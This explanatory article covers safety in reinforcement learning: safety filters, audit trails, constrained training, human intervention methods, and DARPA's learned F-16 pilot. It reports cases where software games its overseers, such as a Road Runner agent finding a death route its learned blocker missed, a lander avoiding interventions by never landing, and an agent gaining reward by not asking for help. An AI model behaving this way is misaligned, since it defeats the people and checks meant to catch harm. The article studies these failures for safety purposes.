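# Human oversight, constraints and audit trails in reinforcement learning for finance, health support and autonomous vehicles

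## Reinforcement learning and the places where people, limits and records enter

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which software tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to increase them. It became widely known through games such as backgammon, Go and Atari video games, where a bad move can only lose the game. Engineers and doctors have since tried it on robots, aircraft, cars, hospital treatment, health coaching and stock trading, where a bad action can injure someone or lose money. In those settings, developers have people ready to intervene, set limits that the software cannot exceed, and keep records so that others can check its decisions afterwards.

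### States, actions, rewards and policies

A hypothetical motorised cart carries meals along hospital corridors. Several times a second, its sensors measure its position, its distance from the nearest person and its battery charge, which together make up the state. The software then picks an action, in this case a speed. When the meal arrives, the software receives a reward, which is always a single number, here 10 for a hot meal and 6 for a lukewarm one. The policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to the action it takes. At first the policy may pick speeds almost at random, but training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

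Training aims to maximize total reward over time, but researchers usually discount later rewards. A reward *t* steps away is multiplied by γ<sup>t</sup>, where γ (gamma) is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a point that arrives 100 steps ahead counts for about 0.37 of a point. Rewards also tend to come late. The cart, for example, makes hundreds of speed choices before the meal arrives. Most training methods therefore learn a value function, which estimates the future reward that follows from each state, and use it to judge single actions.

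The cart's reward depends only on the temperature of the meal. Brushing past a patient does not lower the reward, so training will not discourage it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a drone that relays network traffic could raise its throughput by flying too close to obstacles.

### Why trial and error is a problem outside a simulator

A learner finds out which actions earn reward by trying them, including actions that turn out badly. In a simulator, the cart can hit virtual patients repeatedly without harming anyone. In a real corridor, the software would have to hurt someone to learn that a speed is dangerous, and it would need many trips to learn how dangerous. If one brisk trip in 100 ends in a collision, there is still a 37% chance that 100 brisk trips will pass without one. It takes about 300 collision-free trips in a row to conclude,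 with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 100.

Builders commonly get around this by training in a simulator or using offline learning. A simulator may leave out things that real people do, such as stepping backwards out of a doorway. In offline learning, the software learns only from records collected earlier, whereas in online learning it updates its policy from its own actions while in use. The records cover only the actions that somebody took. If porters never pushed a cart faster than walking pace, their logs don't show what happens at higher speeds. The same gap affects off-policy evaluation, which uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how a new policy would perform.

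Learning also undermines the usual way of showing that a machine is safe. Industries such as defence and aviation rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. This argument depends on predictions about what the system will do. In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) pointed out that a learning system's behaviour may change over time, while engineers mostly carry out the traditional analyses before a system enters service. They sketched a replacement argument in which the system should always be in a configuration known to be safe, changing safely to a new one, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. They left the evidence for each claim to later work, so the paper does not establish whether engineers can prove these claims.

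### One decision in a guarded system

Safeguards apply at particular points on the path from a proposed action to a physical movement. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) details such a path for robots in general, whether or not RL produced their software. Its design puts a separate layer between the software that chooses actions and the machinery that carries them out. The meal cart's actions can follow the same path.

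The policy outputs a proposed speed of 1.5 metres per second. A safety filter, which is a separate component, checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors and replaces it if it is unsafe. In the scheme of Qin and colleagues, a check can allow the action, modify it, deny it or escalate it to a person. Here a patient with a walking frame is four metres ahead, so the filter cuts the speed to 0.6 metres per second.

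Further on, a bed blocks the corridor, and the only way round is through a ward that the cart may not enter without permission. This time the check escalates the request to a porter, who sees it and the reason for it on a screen and can approve it, refuse it or steer the cart by remote control. If no porter answers within a minute, the cart pulls in to the wall and stops. This is its fallback, a simple predetermined behaviour for when the learned policy fails or its data are missing.

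Checking continues after an action starts, because a safe action can become unsafe. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a robot has permission to grasp an object with reduced force and speed. When a person walks into its working area, the monitor pauses the robot and calls for supervision.

Each of these steps leaves an entry in the audit trail, which a reviewer can use to reconstruct a decision. Qin and colleagues list the software's proposals, the rules in force, the result of each check, sensor data during execution, alerts, recovery actions, human interventions and the final outcome. For a learning system, the trail also needs to include the policy version, since the same state may lead to a different action after an update. One entry for the cart might hold the time, the sensor readings, policy version 14, a proposed speed of 1.5, an executed speed of 0.6, the name of the rule that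 changed it, an empty field for human action, and the result, "passed without contact".

The log entry needs both the speed the policy requested and the speed at which the cart actually moved. A reviewer who saw only the actual speed could not tell that the policy had requested 1.5 metres per second and that only the filter kept the cart at 0.6. The difference also matters for training because, as Bista explains, what happened in the corridor resulted from the cart moving at 0.6. If the software learns from the record as though the cart had moved at 1.5, it will credit the safe passage to a speed the cart never reached.

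Qin and colleagues prove that no request can reach the machinery in their design without passing the checks. The proof assumes that the machinery accepts commands from nowhere else, which on a real robot depends on wiring and access rights. In their 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions drifted during execution, unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. The monitor's detection rate of 61.3% deserves less weight because the simulation gave the monitor a fixed chance of detecting each violation, between 0.3 and 0.9 depending on the environment and 0.60 on average. The result therefore mostly reflects that setting. The monitor's detection rate on a physical robot has not yet been measured.

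### Limits on the average and limits on every action

Most research on safe RL writes safety into the mathematics of training. The ordinary model of an RL problem is the Markov decision process, a formal description of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm separately from reward, and a limit *d* on it. In the form that Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, give for one or more costs, the problem with a single cost is

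$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here π is the policy, *s* the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward, *c* the cost and 𝔼 the average over many runs. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among all policies whose expected discounted cost is at most *d*. Current work still starts from this model. For example, *SGPC* (2026), a paper on a new training method, uses the same cost limit.

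The limit applies to an average. Suppose that on a brisk trip the cart delivers a hot meal (10 points) but ends up in a collision 2% of the time, while on a slow trip it delivers a lukewarm meal (6 points) and never hits anyone. Each collision counts as 1 toward the limit *d*, which the hospital sets at 0.01 collisions per trip. For simplicity, the software chooses a speed once, at the start of the trip, so no discounting is needed.

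| Policy | Average reward per trip | Expected collisions in 1,000 trips | Within the limit of 0.01 per trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brisk | 10 | 20 | No |
| Brisk on a random half of trips | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | Yes |

The solution to the CMDP is the policy in the middle row, which earns the most reward possible within the limit and uses the whole allowance. Under this policy, the cart hits about ten people in 1,000 trips without malfunctioning or breaking the constraint. This is an expected-cost constraint, which limits harm averaged over many runs and so permits occasional harm. A hard constraint is enforced on every action, overriding the policy if necessary. If the hospital forbids any speed that could lead to a collision, only the policy in the bottom row remains, and reward falls by two points per trip.

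The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this weakness with a chemical process that has a maximum temperature. A CMDP guarantees only that expected overheating stays below a threshold over many runs, so any single run may still overheat. *Safe Score Matching* (2026), which proposes a training method built on hard constraints, adds that the average is also taken over starting conditions. Harm can therefore be concentrated in one place. If the cart serves ten corridors equally and hits someone on one trip in ten in the narrowest corridor but never elsewhere, the overall collision rate is again 0.01. Discounting loosens the limit further on long runs, because with γ at 0.99 a collision at step 100 counts only 0.37 times as much as one at the start.

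Kushwaha and Biron distinguish both forms from a chance constraint, which requires the system to stay within safe states for the whole run with at least a stated probability. A chance constraint of 99% would allow up to one run in 100 to leave the safe states. It counts a run with one light scrape the same as a run with five serious crashes, whereas an expected cost adds up the collisions.

Software commonly solves a CMDP with a Lagrange multiplier, written λ (lambda). The multiplier is a price, in reward points, for each unit of cost. With *J<sub>R</sub>* for the expected discounted reward and *J<sub>C</sub>* for the expected discounted cost, training looks for a policy that maximises

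$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

While the policy exceeds the limit, the algorithm raises the multiplier λ, which increases the penalty for harm. When the policy stays below the limit, the algorithm lowers λ, though never below zero. Bista describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

For the cart, the penalty per collision settles at 200 points, which is the 4 extra points a brisk trip earns over a slow one divided by the 0.02 expected collisions it adds. Subtracting a fixed number of points for a collision is unreliable because the designer must know the right number beforehand. Bista warns that software may still choose a collision despite a penalty of 100 points if the expected reward elsewhere is high enough. With that penalty, a brisk trip is worth 10 minus 2, or 8 points, which still beats 6 for a slow trip, so the cart always drives briskly and hits 20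 people in 1,000 trips.

When the multiplier is learned, training can swing between two policies. Just below 200, the best response is to drive briskly on every trip, and just above 200, it is to drive slowly on every trip. Bista notes this tendency to oscillate and adds that the policy may break the limit while the multiplier is still adjusting. Breaking the limit hardly matters in a simulator, but on a ward it means collisions during training, even if the finished policy would comply.

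Hard constraints avoid this but require more knowledge. The filter must detect an unsafe action before it happens, so it needs working sensors and a sound prediction of what the machine will do next. Control engineers often build such filters from barrier functions, which measure how close a system is to an unsafe state. A filter can also be too strict. Bragg and Habli argued that excessive constraints might reduce overall safety under some conditions. For example, a cart limited to a slow walk could block a resuscitation team running down the corridor. An average limit is a sensible choice for small, frequent harms such as late meals, but is poorly suited to collisions.

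### What people do, and at which stage

A human in the loop approves, blocks or replaces individual actions. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. The porter who answers the cart's request is in the loop for that decision and on the loop for the rest of the shift. Qin and colleagues distinguish five kinds of human authority: approval before every action, approval only when the system escalates, the power to interrupt, the power to take over direct control, and review afterwards. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning is too late to prevent a collision, but can have the policy changed or withdrawn.

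The role a person can play depends on how quickly decisions must be made. A porter can approve a route or a trip into a restricted ward, but can't approve several speed choices a second and must leave those to the filter. Taking over is also limited by time, because the person has to notice the danger, understand it and act before the cart reaches it.

These roles differ between training, release, use and retraining. During training, a supervisor can block or penalise a dangerous action, and the policy changes as a result. Kushwaha and Biron report that researchers often use "human-in-loop RL" for training in which supervisors penalise unsafe actions or replace them with better ones. A product described as having a human in the loop may therefore have had one only during training. At release, people use simulations, trials and off-policy evaluation to decide whether a particular version of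 the policy is fit for use. During use, they approve or watch its actions, or take over. Retraining produces a new policy, to which the earlier tests do not automatically apply. With online learning, every update is in effect a small release, and someone has to decide which updates can go live without a fresh test.

People who check a machine's output are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. A porter who has approved 200 sensible requests may approve the next one without looking at the camera. The audit trail would record a human approval whether or not the porter looked. To tell whether the porter checked, a reviewer would need more data, such as how long the porter took and how often porters refuse deliberately wrong requests.

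### What evidence of effectiveness would consist of

A safeguard works if it leads to fewer harms than there would be without it, and if the resulting loss of performance and extra labour are known. For the cart's filter, the clearest test would be to run the same policy in the same corridors with the filter on and off, and count collisions in each case. If the policy changed too, nobody could tell whether the filter or the new policy had made the difference.

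Safety measures often come with other numbers that are easier to collect. Bista lists several, including the share of runs or steps with a violation, the severity of the worst violation, the time taken to return to a safe state, and the excess cost that builds up during training. Another is the intervention rate, which is how often the filter changes an action. That rate alone is a poor measure of harm. A filter that intervened 500 times may have prevented 500 collisions or slowed the cart 500 times for an empty wheelchair. The rate may fall because the policy has learned to propose safer speeds or because a dirty sensor has stopped detecting people.

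When harms are rare, a direct comparison requires many trips. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in collisions from 20 to 10 per 1,000 trips, by the usual statistical standard, a hospital would need about 2,300 trips with the filter and as many without it. No hospital would agree to the trips without it. Builders therefore test the system without the filter in a simulator, or compare with the period before the filter was installed, when other things may also have differed. They can also count near misses, which are more frequent than collisions. Bragg and Habli recommended watching for early warning signs of this kind during operation, since accident statistics are available only after someone has been harmed. A warning sign is useful evidence to the extent that it precedes accidents, and establishing that also requires data.

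The drawbacks are easier to establish. The filter can reduce the cart's reward by up to 4 points a trip, the full amount if it holds the cart to the slow speed throughout. The porters' workload depends on how often the system calls for help. If it does so on 5% of trips and each request takes a porter two minutes, 1,000 trips take 100 minutes of porter time, plus any time spent walking to the cart.

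## People who block or correct a learner during training

When a person blocks a harmful action during training, the software can still learn from the attempt. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used Atari games to study whether software could learn a task this way without a single catastrophe, and how much human time that would take. Robotics researchers have since adapted the method to physical machines, where the person usually takes the controls for a few seconds and the software learns from the takeover.

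### Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. A car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Atari games contain no such actions, so the researchers picked an outcome to forbid in each of three games. In Pong, the paddle must not come close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the player must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, the player's bird must not die on the first level. A player can avoid each of these outcomes at the last moment, so the overseer had to recognise imminent danger but did not have to be good at the game.

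For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. The software proposed an action, and the person either let it through or replaced it with a safe one. When the person replaced an action, the software received a penalty for its proposal instead of the game's normal reward, even though the game never carried the proposed action out. Without the penalty, training would not discourage the software from proposing blocked actions.

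The researchers also used each decision as a labelled example to train a classifier, the Blocker, to predict which actions the person would block. They set its threshold low, which blocks some safe actions but lets fewer catastrophic ones through. The Blocker then took over from the person, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

With no oversight, the software caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the person and then the Blocker overseeing it, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

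The researchers also tested the penalty alone, penalizing the software for each catastrophe without blocking any. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the software could gain in a whole game, so a catastrophe could never be worthwhile. Catastrophes became much rarer but did not stop in any of the three games.

In Pong, the researchers traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old lesson while it trains on new data. Once the software avoids the bottom of the screen, its recent experience contains few examples of the penalty. Even after the software had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. It proposed about one catastrophic action per 100 games while learning continued, and none when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. It is therefore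 risky for a supervisor to remove the block because the policy now behaves well if the policy is still learning.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by software it had not been trained with, including a version that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering it. Road Runner was harder because deaths on the first level look more varied and because dying can raise the score. Dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where the software scores more easily than on the second.

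An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the software found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The Blocker let this through, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

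A classifier that makes few errors on average can still fail in this way, because training on reward steers the software towards any of the classifier's errors that increase reward. A learned blocker therefore needs testing against software that has trained for a long time with the blocker in place, as well as on a sample of past decisions.

### How many hours the person must watch

Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time, *C*, with a simple formula:

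$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the time a person needs to judge one action, ρ (rho) is the number of actions the person sees for each catastrophic one, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per action, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough. Multiplying the three gives about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

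As an invented example, suppose that one action in 1,000 is catastrophic, the classifier needs 500 examples and each label takes 0.2 seconds. The person then has to judge 500,000 actions, which takes about 28 hours. If catastrophes become rarer and nothing else changes, the time grows in proportion:

| Share of actions that are catastrophic | Actions to judge | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500,000 | 28 hours |
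| 1 in 10,000 | 5 million | 278 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50 million | 2,778 hours |

The last row is about 69 working weeks of 40 hours, nearly all of it spent looking at safe actions. A blocker therefore takes longer to train when the software is safer. In Pong, once the software had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one action in 100,000 was catastrophic. Saunders and colleagues calculated that labelling would have taken 110 days without a break if they had started with software at that stage. At 0.8 seconds per action, the overseer would have seen one catastrophic proposal every 22 hours, and few people could stay alert for that long with nothing to do. For Montezuma's Revenge, a larger game in which the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms, they estimated at least a year of watching.

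They suggested several ways to cut the time a person spends supervising. Software that deliberately seeks out catastrophes early in training would supply examples faster, and better classifiers would need fewer examples. A system could also call the person only when it comes near a danger or enters an unfamiliar situation, but the part that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

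### Takeovers on physical robots

Robots can't practise for 100 million steps, so robotics researchers have the operator demonstrate a better action as well as stop a bad one. The software has to learn as much as possible from each minute of help.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms. The operator first records 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task. The arm then practises by itself while the operator watches and can take over with a 3D mouse. The operator is therefore on the loop for most of the session, although the system's name says "human-in-the-loop". The arm earns a one-point reward only when a classifier detects from camera images that the task is complete.

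HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience, one that starts with the demonstrations and one that collects what happens during practice. The operator's corrections go into both, while the policy's own actions go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its examples from each store, which gives the corrections extra weight. If the first store held 2,000 steps and the second 20,000, training would use each correction 11 times as often as a step the policy took by itself. The software uses the corrections to estimate which actions lead to reward rather than just copying them, so it can end up faster or more reliable than the operator.

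The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, which trains a policy to imitate the operator's corrections. For the tasks below, both methods had the same number of practice episodes and a similar amount of human help, and the researchers ran 100 test trials per task.

| Task | HIL-SERL training time | Success with HG-DAgger | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
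| Clipping a cable into a holder | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time on average across all the tasks. HIL-SERL also cut the average time per attempt from 9.6 to 5.4 seconds. A perfect score in 100 trials is strong evidence of skill, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

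To separate the effect of the corrections from that of the demonstrations, Luo, Xu and colleagues also gave the software 200 demonstrations but no corrections during practice. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for a third task, flipping an object in a pan.

The fraction of time steps under the operator's control, averaged over 20 episodes, fell during training and eventually reached 0%. In tasks that involve contact, a low-level controller also provided physical protection by limiting the commands that reached the arm, so that even random actions during practice would be safe.

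HIL-SERL needs a reward for completing the task. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) showed that the operator's decision to step in can serve as the reward. Their method gives −1 to the action just before an intervention and 0 to every other action. They give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Software that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, but software that treats the intervention as a penalty can learn to avoid the situation, because the value function passes part of the penalty back to earlier actions.

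This makes the method less dependent on the operator's skill at the task. In one simulated walking task, the expert's own actions earned only about 20% of the reference score. With this expert's help, RLIF reached 103% of that score, while HG-DAgger reached 12%. But the simulated expert used a separate estimate of how well things were going to decide when to step in, and that estimate could be much better than its own actions. When the expert stepped in at random moments instead, RLIF reached only 19%, so the method still needs an operator who recognises mistakes.

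Luo, Dong and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with a human operator. After 20 minutes of training, the arm could insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. They left the safety of this kind of training to future work.

### Handing routine corrections to software

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot with about seven minutes of human supervision each. Each session took less than 15 minutes, including computing time. The robots started with no prior training and received no reward. When the operator took over, the software learned a value of +1 for the operator's action and −1 for the action the operator overruled. It then spread these values to earlier situations, much as RLIF does, and an additional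 term kept the policy close to the operator's actions.

In one task, which resembled the meal cart's job, a robot had to travel along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only camera and depth images, while people walked around it. In 20 trials of each test, the robot succeeded in 85% with fixed obstacles and 90% with a moving person, while a policy that imitated a similar amount of human driving succeeded in 50% and 45%. When a person suddenly stepped in front of it, the robot stopped and later resumed correctly in all 20 trials, compared with 60% for the imitation policy.

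A long task can occupy an operator for hours. *UniIntervene* (2026) leaves much of the decision to intervene to a trained model. The model estimates whether the robot is still making progress. If progress stalls, it picks a promising state from earlier interventions and steers the robot towards it. This reduced human interventions and raised success on several real tasks.

That model learns before practice begins and then stays fixed, while the policy it supervises keeps changing. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addressed this mismatch with a scheduler that learns alongside the policy. At each decision point, the scheduler gives control to the policy in training, to a controller that steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, or to CodePolicy, which runs a programmed sequence of movements based on where the cameras locate the objects. The scheduler loses some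 reward whenever it chooses either of the last two, which discourages unnecessary assistance.

Constant help could hide whether the policy has improved, so the system reserves regular periods in which the policy must act without automated help. These periods get longer if the arm makes enough progress and stays near the demonstrated path several times in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or someone has to interrupt it for safety. A person can still take over at any time.

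Lin and colleagues compared four systems on five tasks with a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. One system, AutoSERL, uses a single demonstration to automate recovery. They tested each final policy in 60 episodes per task.

| System | Average success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| AutoSERL | 73.67% | 14.29% |
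| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The 54.03% for HIL-SERL covers all of training. The 0% that Luo, Xu and colleagues reported covers only the end of training, on different tasks, so the two figures do not conflict.

The 0.77% covers only human help. With UniIntervene++, a person or an automated helper controlled the arm for 56.04% of the training steps, so the system needed about as much help as HIL-SERL but got nearly all of it from software. The automated help depended heavily on engineering for each task. With both CodePolicy and human corrections removed, success fell to zero on the two tasks tested. On one of these tasks, moving a ring, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as its unassisted success rose from zero to 88%.

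Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the arm for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. But someone had to be ready throughout the session to take over in an emergency. Lin and colleagues report that most human takeovers came early, when the untrained policy could enter unsafe states. The person's remaining job is therefore mainly about safety, and involves long stretches of watching with little to do.

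### An agent that learns when to ask

A system that could reliably ask for help would let the person stop watching. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a game between a software agent and a human. At each step, the agent chooses to "play" (act by itself) or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can change the action or shut the system down only when the agent asks and the human oversees. Otherwise, the agent's proposed action goes ahead.

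The human therefore cannot intervene if the agent never asks. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out a forced override to study situations where one would be impractical or impossible. Protection then depends entirely on whether the agent benefits from asking at the right moments.

Their main guarantee concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in a particular state. If the switch does not lower the agent's expected reward, it does not lower the human's either. The guarantee holds if the game is a Markov potential game, in which the expected reward of each side has the form

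$$V^{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U^{\text{agent}}(\pi_{\text{human}}), \qquad V^{\text{human}} = \Phi + U^{\text{human}}(\pi_{\text{agent}}).$$

Both sides share the quantity Φ (phi), and each also has a private term, *U*, that depends only on what the other side does. If the agent changes its behaviour and the human does not, the agent's private term stays the same, so any gain for the agent must come from a rise in Φ. That rise also benefits the human, but the human's private term might fall. Overman and Bayati therefore add the ask-burden assumption, that this term never falls when the agent asks less often. Under both conditions, if the agent gains by asking less often, the human does not lose.

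The meal cart would not meet the first condition. The food cools while the cart waits for a porter, which lowers the cart's reward. The cart would therefore get more reward by not asking, even where a patient might get hurt.

The simplest way to satisfy both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. The guarantee then holds by definition, because whatever benefits one benefits the other equally. Writing a reward that reflects what the human cares about is the difficult part. Overman and Bayati's version requires a list of the unsafe actions in every state. In their first experiment, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, a call for help is then worthwhile if the risk of an unsafe action exceeds 0.4%. If the designer had set the penalty for an unsafe action at 5 points, the agent would act without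 asking for help at risks of up to 4%.

Small differences between the two rewards can also matter. Overman and Bayati prove that if each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ (kappa) per step, the human's loss from the agent's switch is at most 4κ/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.99 and κ is only 0.1, that limit is 40 points, almost as much as the penalty for an unsafe action. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the proof does not rule out a large one.

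In the first experiment, an agent learned an efficient route through a grid, and the researchers then put lava on that route. A simulated human could recognise lava but did not know the way, and corrected the agent by choosing a random safe move. The share of unsafe actions fell from about 15% to zero, and the rate of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%. The second experiment used office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with one language model as the agent and another in the human's role. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. These results show that two programs can learn to coordinate when the reward identifies the dangers. No people took part, so the experiments did not test how a person would respond after hundreds of requests.

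### Whether fewer interventions mean more safety

Luo, Xu and colleagues take a falling intervention rate as a sign that the policy is improving. This is reasonable for competence at the task, and their separate tests support it. As with the cart's filter, a falling rate is weaker evidence of safety, because people step in for many reasons besides danger. *UniIntervene* concludes that the main problem in this kind of robot training is slow, unproductive exploration rather than catastrophic failure. Much of the fall may therefore come from the robot getting stuck less often.

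The operator's habits also affect the rate. Luo, Xu and colleagues intervened often at first, then deliberately less as the policy improved. They advise against repeated long takeovers that finish the task, since these can inflate the software's estimate of its own performance. When operators follow this approach, the rate will fall partly because they choose to intervene less.

Software can also avoid interventions without doing its job. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated spacecraft to land while an automated supervisor stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the craft avoided interventions by never approaching the ground, so it did not land. Many useless policies can avoid interventions when a supervisor intervenes on only a few dangerous actions. The best policy is the only one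 that can avoid them if the supervisor intervenes on every action except the best one. The craft did land with the researchers' own method, which also penalises the software for moving away from an earlier policy that already contains some knowledge of the task. The researchers tested only simulated supervisors.

In that example the spacecraft was harmless but useless. In Lin and colleagues' towel-folding task, a person controlled the arm for 0.00% of training with UniIntervene++, yet the finished policy still failed 15% of its tests. The Road Runner result is more worrying for safety, because when the software found a way of dying that the Blocker did not recognise, those deaths produced no interventions.

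The same thing can happen when a human supervisor's attention fades. Suppose that in its first month of training the meal cart makes 10 dangerous moves per 1,000 trips. The porter stops nine of them, but the tenth causes a collision. The porter also steps in 91 times because the cart is stuck. Six months later, the cart no longer gets stuck but still makes 10 dangerous moves per 1,000 trips. The porter, who now has little to do, stops only five. Interventions have fallen from 100 to five, while collisions have risen from one to five.

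To tell these cases apart, researchers have to count harms separately and test the policy without human help. Saunders and colleagues counted every catastrophe, so their results are better evidence about safety than those of most of the robot studies. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which trains a robot arm with human corrections on five tasks, reports autonomous success separately from human intervention and includes tests of final policies without human help. These tests measure safety only if they record what went wrong. In the corridor trials by Peng and colleagues, a robot failed if it hit something or got stuck, and the success rates don't separate the two. Their emergency-stop test is closer to a direct measure of safety, but 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 14%.

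## Automatic safety limits on a learned fighter pilot

Since 2022, the US military has let learned software fly a real fighter jet through the manoeuvres of a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. A person supervising the software in a dogfight can have only about a second to take over before it does damage, and the flights had both safety pilots aboard and automatic limits on what the aircraft could do. They were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified for research.

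### From the simulator to the aircraft

ACE started with simulated fights. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, eight research teams entered software agents, and the winner beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one of the agents. As a fight developed, the agent's top-level policy chose among several other policies, each specialised for a different part of the engagement.

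According to The Washington Times (2024), the agent that beat the pilot had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the simulations also had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added one before the real flights.

Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported that the agents came from four developers and that using the X-62A let the programme skip a planned phase with smaller aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 12 flights in 16 days, including flights for a separate programme on longer-range combat. The agents fully controlled the manoeuvres but had to stay within the test airspace, and their opponents were simulated.

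In September 2023, an agent flew against a human pilot in a real F-16, with simulated weapons. The agent began with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with its opponent. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, gives the closest approach as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft were 1.1 seconds apart.

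### How new software got onto the aircraft

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Engineers loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded them after take-off. In the 2022 tests, they could revise an agent using data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

Colonel James Valpiani, who headed the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an agent flew only after simulations had shown that it was routinely safe. Johns Hopkins APL coordinated the changes for each flight, including changes to test plans, control laws and other onboard software. The team checked safety and training rules in the software beforehand. These accounts leave out who approved each change and which tests it had to pass.

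An official quoted by AFRL credited the fast pace to the aircraft's safety trip system. Similarly, Valpiani told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the X-62A can carry immature software that may perform badly, because the limits around it keep the crew and the aircraft safe. Approval of a new agent therefore depends less on the agent than on the protection around it. This is a practical answer to Bragg and Habli's worry about systems that change after their safety analysis, provided that the protection stays the same and works with any agent.

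### What officials reported

Safety pilots could disengage the agent independently but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights, according to Kohler. Hefron said pilots never had to take control in the earlier flights either. The Debrief quoted an Air Force Test Pilot School colonel as saying there were no violations of the training rules, which set out pilots' safety and ethical norms.

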